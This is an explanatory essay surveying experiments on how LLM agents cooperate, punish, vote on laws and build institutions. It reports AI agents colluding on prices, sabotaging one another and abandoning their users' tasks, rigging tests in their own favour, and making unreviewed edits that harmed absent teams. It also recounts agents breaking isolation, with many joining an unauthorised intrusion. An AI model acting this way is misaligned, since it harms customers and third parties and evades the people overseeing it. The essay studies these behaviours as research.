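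### Rewards instead of fines

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment on choosing sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model each chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project, which returned 1.6 tokens for each one contributed. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on fines and rewards, which followed the same rules as in the experiment with people. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round.

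| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Fines per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
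| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-4o models sustained cooperation. The o1 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, often free-rode, and contributions among o1-mini agents eventually fell to zero. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could punish it. The o1-preview figures come from a single run, while the other figures in the table are averages of five runs.

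The models that cooperated relied on rewards, whereas people mostly used fines. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a fine destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Even rare fines therefore lowered Llama agents' earnings to 46.8 tokens a round, from the roughly 51 they would have earned without fines by the game's payoff formula. Rewards had no clear effect on people's contributions in Gürerk's experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

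Fines also worked differently among language models in later tests. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding punishment to a public-goods game slightly lowered contributions. In every model except the 32-billion-parameter one, agents that contributed more were punished more, as in the cities where people fined contributors. Revenge can't explain this pattern, because agents that had just been punished were about as likely as others to punish in the next round.

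In more recent work, agents usually do not free-ride. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a public-goods game with eleven models. By the end, seven were contributing more than at the start, three the same and one less. People's contributions usually fall in such games, and a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators showed the same decline, from 48 to 7 percent of its tokens. Most of the models were therefore more cooperative than people, which makes them poor stand-ins for either people or selfish agents.

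### Ten generations of advice

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether cooperation would last across generations of agents. Twelve agents decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds. The better-performing half survived. New agents read the survivors' advice, wrote their own strategies and played the next game.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. It rose only slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and often collapsed. When agents could spend their own resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and earned somewhat more, while the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. All these models are now old, and each population contained only one model.

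The changes may not have come from selection. If a model tends to write more generous strategies when it rewrites earlier ones, generosity will rise even if survival is random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison group without selection to check for this. Its agents also aren't told the rules of their market, so they can't work out a winning strategy in advance.

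### Sharing a fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents a shared stock of fish that regrew unless they caught too many. Nobody told the agents how their catch would affect later payoffs. In each round they chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, saw how others had done, and proposed and voted on a norm for the group. Some agents started with altruistic instructions, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant.

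The model the agents ran on mattered more than the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents. When fish regrew quickly, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in how long groups lasted, and the initial mix for only 2 percent. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30. Altruistic groups running on smaller models sometimes caught so little that members starved. When fish regrew slowly, starting with altruistic agents helped groups running on larger models, but groups running on smaller models soon collapsed whatever their initial mix.

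Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Groups that could neither learn from one another nor vote on a norm lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only vote lasted 27, and those that started selfish lasted 38. Letting selfish agents see who was doing well may have led them to copy whoever was overfishing. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, so its success is evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes agents worse at cooperating.

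More sophisticated agents can still do worse as a group. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for one to six of them, as cars might compete for charging points. The agents ran on very small language models (124 to 410 million parameters). In each round, an agent could try to use the resource or hold back. It scored a point for trying if there was room for everyone who tried, or for holding back if there wasn't.

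Groups of varied models that learned from their results rarely overloaded the resource when it had room for well over half of them. When it had less room, they overloaded it more often than the simplest agents, which just tossed weighted coins. Agents that could also form factions overloaded a resource with a single place in 91.5 percent of rounds, while seven of the simplest agents would overload it in about 26 percent.

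But Johnson weighted the coins so that, on average, the number of agents that tried matched the room available. The other groups had to find that balance themselves, so part of the simple agents' advantage came from Johnson's weighting. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the same game, and the more capable ones again did worse.

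### Agents that write their own laws

People designed the institutions in these experiments, even when agents voted on norms. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) instead let agents write binding laws. Five agents shared a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to stay in the group. They could propose laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, imposed penalties, moved resources between agents or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal and showed the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved a law, the software enforced it in every later round.

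Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with 40 runs for each condition. When fish were plentiful, groups survived with no starvation in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons. When the fishery could eventually feed only four of the five agents, laws made almost no difference, and groups survived with no starvation in 2.5 percent of runs.

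The agents thought of expelling members but seldom voted for it. Across the ordinary runs, they passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits and under 2 percent of laws whose preview named a member to expel. Rehm then put the same expulsion law to repeated votes, varying only the time it took effect. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen later, so the preview named no one. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

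Self-interest also affected the votes. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to support their own law when it turned out to expel them instead of another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their own law 85 percent of the time when it expelled another agent, but only 3 percent when it expelled them.

These votes bear on whether AI agents would exclude a weaker group from property. The agents were reluctant to expel a named peer, which might protect such a group, but they were less reluctant when the law didn't immediately identify a victim. For the same reason, a land tax that gradually forced humans to sell might pass more easily than open confiscation. In addition, the members facing expulsion in Rehm's experiment were AI agents who could vote, and humans might not be able to.

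Two changes helped groups survive when fish were scarce. Giving agents more time to reason raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, but every successful group expelled someone. Starting groups with a treasury of 100 fish raised survival by the same amount, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing out those fish.

Agents may also avoid making rules that could hurt them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared constitutions that agents wrote by deliberating with constitutions that an outside program optimised for them. The program's rules directed agents to spend their own tokens on punishing others, while the deliberating agents were reluctant to adopt sanctions on members. One group required members to contribute 1 percent of their wealth each round, but nobody enforced this. Agents read the rules and decided whether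 to comply.

### Too much help

AI agents can also cooperate when people don't want them to. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two agents had separate programming tasks in a shared workspace. One agent, Alice, needed changes to files that belonged to the other, Bob. Alice was supposed to ask a reviewer, who would check that the change didn't harm absent teams. After the first two of twelve tasks, the reviewer became unavailable. Bob could still edit his own files, but he earned points only for his own task and never needed anything from Alice.

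Choudhury and colleagues tested four recent models: Claude-Sonnet-5.5, GPT-6-Luna, and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and DeepSeek V4. In 58.8 percent of runs, the agent in Bob's position made at least one change for the other agent without review. The figure was 95 percent in a second test based on real software projects. On tasks where the obvious change would harm an absent team, 43.7 percent of these unreviewed changes caused that harm, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 almost always found the safe alternative.

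Selfish agents would not have done these favours, because they had nothing to gain. But the agents failed to preserve an institution after the reviewer left, even though their instructions still told them to use it. Agents that were kind to whoever was present could still harm the absent teams, which were in much the same position as owners who can't watch over their property.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several ways of preventing favours with GPT-6-Luna:

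| Condition | Tasks on which an agent did a favour |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 86% |
| Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| Agents told to do only their own task | 0% |

The rule about requests stopped agents from asking each other directly, but owners saw requests meant for the reviewer and acted on them. Telling agents to do only their own tasks worked completely, because it applied to the helper as well as the agent asking, but it also ruled out harmless help. Agents told about the damage from earlier favours kept helping but did less harm.

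When Choudhury and colleagues cut the number of steps an owner could take on each task from 15 to 8, favours fell from 86 to 43 percent of tasks, and with only four steps the favours stopped. Four steps were still enough to help, since owners told to help if possible did so on 87 percent of tasks. Owners seem to have put their own work first and helped when they had time to spare.

### Collusion, conflict and a contest

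Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents set prices for the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Selfish sellers who deal repeatedly can sustain high prices, as the folk theorem predicts, so cooperation among AI agents may come at their customers' expense.

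Agents running on the same model also tended to make the same mistakes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. When agents shared a system of limited capacity with no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

In another experiment, agents had to deal with a dispute that nobody had given them rules for. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all, whereas 98 percent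 of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before making peace.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test how well the program ran in each language and let the winner take over the shared code. One agent proposed tests that looked neutral but were likely to favour its own language, much as people try to shape rules in their own interest. That agent won, and the losers gave up their claims peacefully.

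This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents creating an institution unprompted. They bargained over a rule for deciding who controlled a valuable resource, and the losers kept to it. But the losers also abandoned the tasks their users had given them. AI agents may therefore reach a settlement that works well among themselves while ignoring the people they act for.

An incident outside these experiments involved far more agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found a way to communicate, although they were meant to work in isolation. They developed shared conventions and divided up tasks, as members of a society do, but they also broke the rules people had set for them. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

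### Who sets the stakes?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) questions how much such experiments reveal about AI agents' own norms. Experimenters often tell agents what to maximise. Even when they don't, as in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, they describe the payoffs of a game that the model probably recognises from its training text. The results may then reflect the payoffs and what people have written about the game, rather than what the agents would treat as important elsewhere.

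Anagnou and Salge propose three tests of whether a group has a norm:

1. Does the members' behaviour become more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear if members can no longer reward or punish one another? A pattern that persists can still count if the group once enforced it.
3. Do similar groups sometimes settle on different patterns?

A naming game by Ashery and colleagues passes all three. Pairs of agents from a population of 24 gained 100 points for choosing the same name and lost 50 for choosing different ones. Each population settled on a shared name, which varied between runs. But the points gave agents a reason to match, so the experiment doesn't show which norms they would form without that incentive. Anagnou and Salge also describe a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, which simulated larger populations from the models' measured preferences. Above a certain size, every population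 that agreed on a word chose the same one. The conventions of a very large AI society might therefore depend more on its members' training than on its history.

To meet the objection, experimenters could give agents a realistic task without a score and compare the results with a version that has explicit payoffs. They could compare a model before and after it is trained to be helpful, to see where a tendency comes from. They could also replay records from working groups of agents after removing the means of rewarding and punishing. In each case, Anagnou and Salge want researchers to measure what agents do, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

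The objection is strongest against the public-goods games, in which o1-mini agents repeated textbook arguments for free-riding. It is weaker against the favours between programmers and the disputes over shared code, because nobody offered points for helping or making peace. Experiments with explicit goals can still be informative, since many owners will tell their trading agents to maximise profit. But these experiments provide less evidence about what agents would do when their instructions don't specify a goal.

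### Designing institutions for AI agents

Some researchers want to control groups of agents through institutions instead of relying on each agent's training. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes public rules that specify what agents may do, what happens when they break a rule and how they can regain good standing. Separate software would monitor the agents, apply rewards and penalties, and keep a permanent record.

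Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Pairs of agents ran competing firms and decided how much of several goods to produce. They could collude to raise prices by dividing the goods between them. In 90 simulations without rules, severe collusion occurred 50 percent of the time. A written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement in another 90, but monitoring and penalties reduced the rate to 5.6 percent in a third set of 90.

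The enforcer in this experiment was software with no goals of its own, so the researchers didn't have to solve the old problem of keeping enforcers honest. A society of AI agents that supplied its own enforcers would face that problem.

Written rules can work without enforcement in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a planning agent that had to find a specialist to work on a restricted file. Sending the file to an outside organisation without approval broke the rules but earned 10 points. Using a permitted specialist inside the organisation earned between 2 and 10. Each arrangement had 384 trials, split among four models.

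| Arrangement | Trials in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that blocked violations, using reliable records | 0 |
| Software that blocked violations, using less reliable records | 22 |

The two arrangements with no violations worked differently. Under the detailed written rule, agents never tried to send the file improperly, so the rule changed their actions as well as their statements. With the more reliable blocking software, agents tried in 51 trials and then finished the task legitimately in 44 of them. Like the law merchant's judge, the software depended on accurate records.

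A written ban failed to stop collusion between firms, perhaps because the firms had more to lose by obeying than the planning agent did. That agent could always ask for approval and earn 9 points, so obeying never meant giving up more than one point. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Promises seem similarly fragile. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their own interest.

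Rules can also affect agents in ways their designers didn't intend. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and no request could exceed 30. Selfish agents that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30 in none of 256 requests when the limit was hidden, but in 7 when they could see it. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number of such requests rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to request only what they needed eliminated these requests in both groups.

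Törnberg proposes testing whole institutions by placing matched populations of agents under different rules, which researchers can't do with human societies. He sets out seven principles for designing these institutions. Among them are that agents who benefit from a shared service should contribute to it, that agents should be able to appeal decisions, and that humans should set the overall goals. He has started a journal for AI research agents, MoltJournal, where the agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers. Researchers could use the same method to test whether agents preserve property. They could start one population with secure property rights and another without, then withdraw enforcement and see which rules survive.
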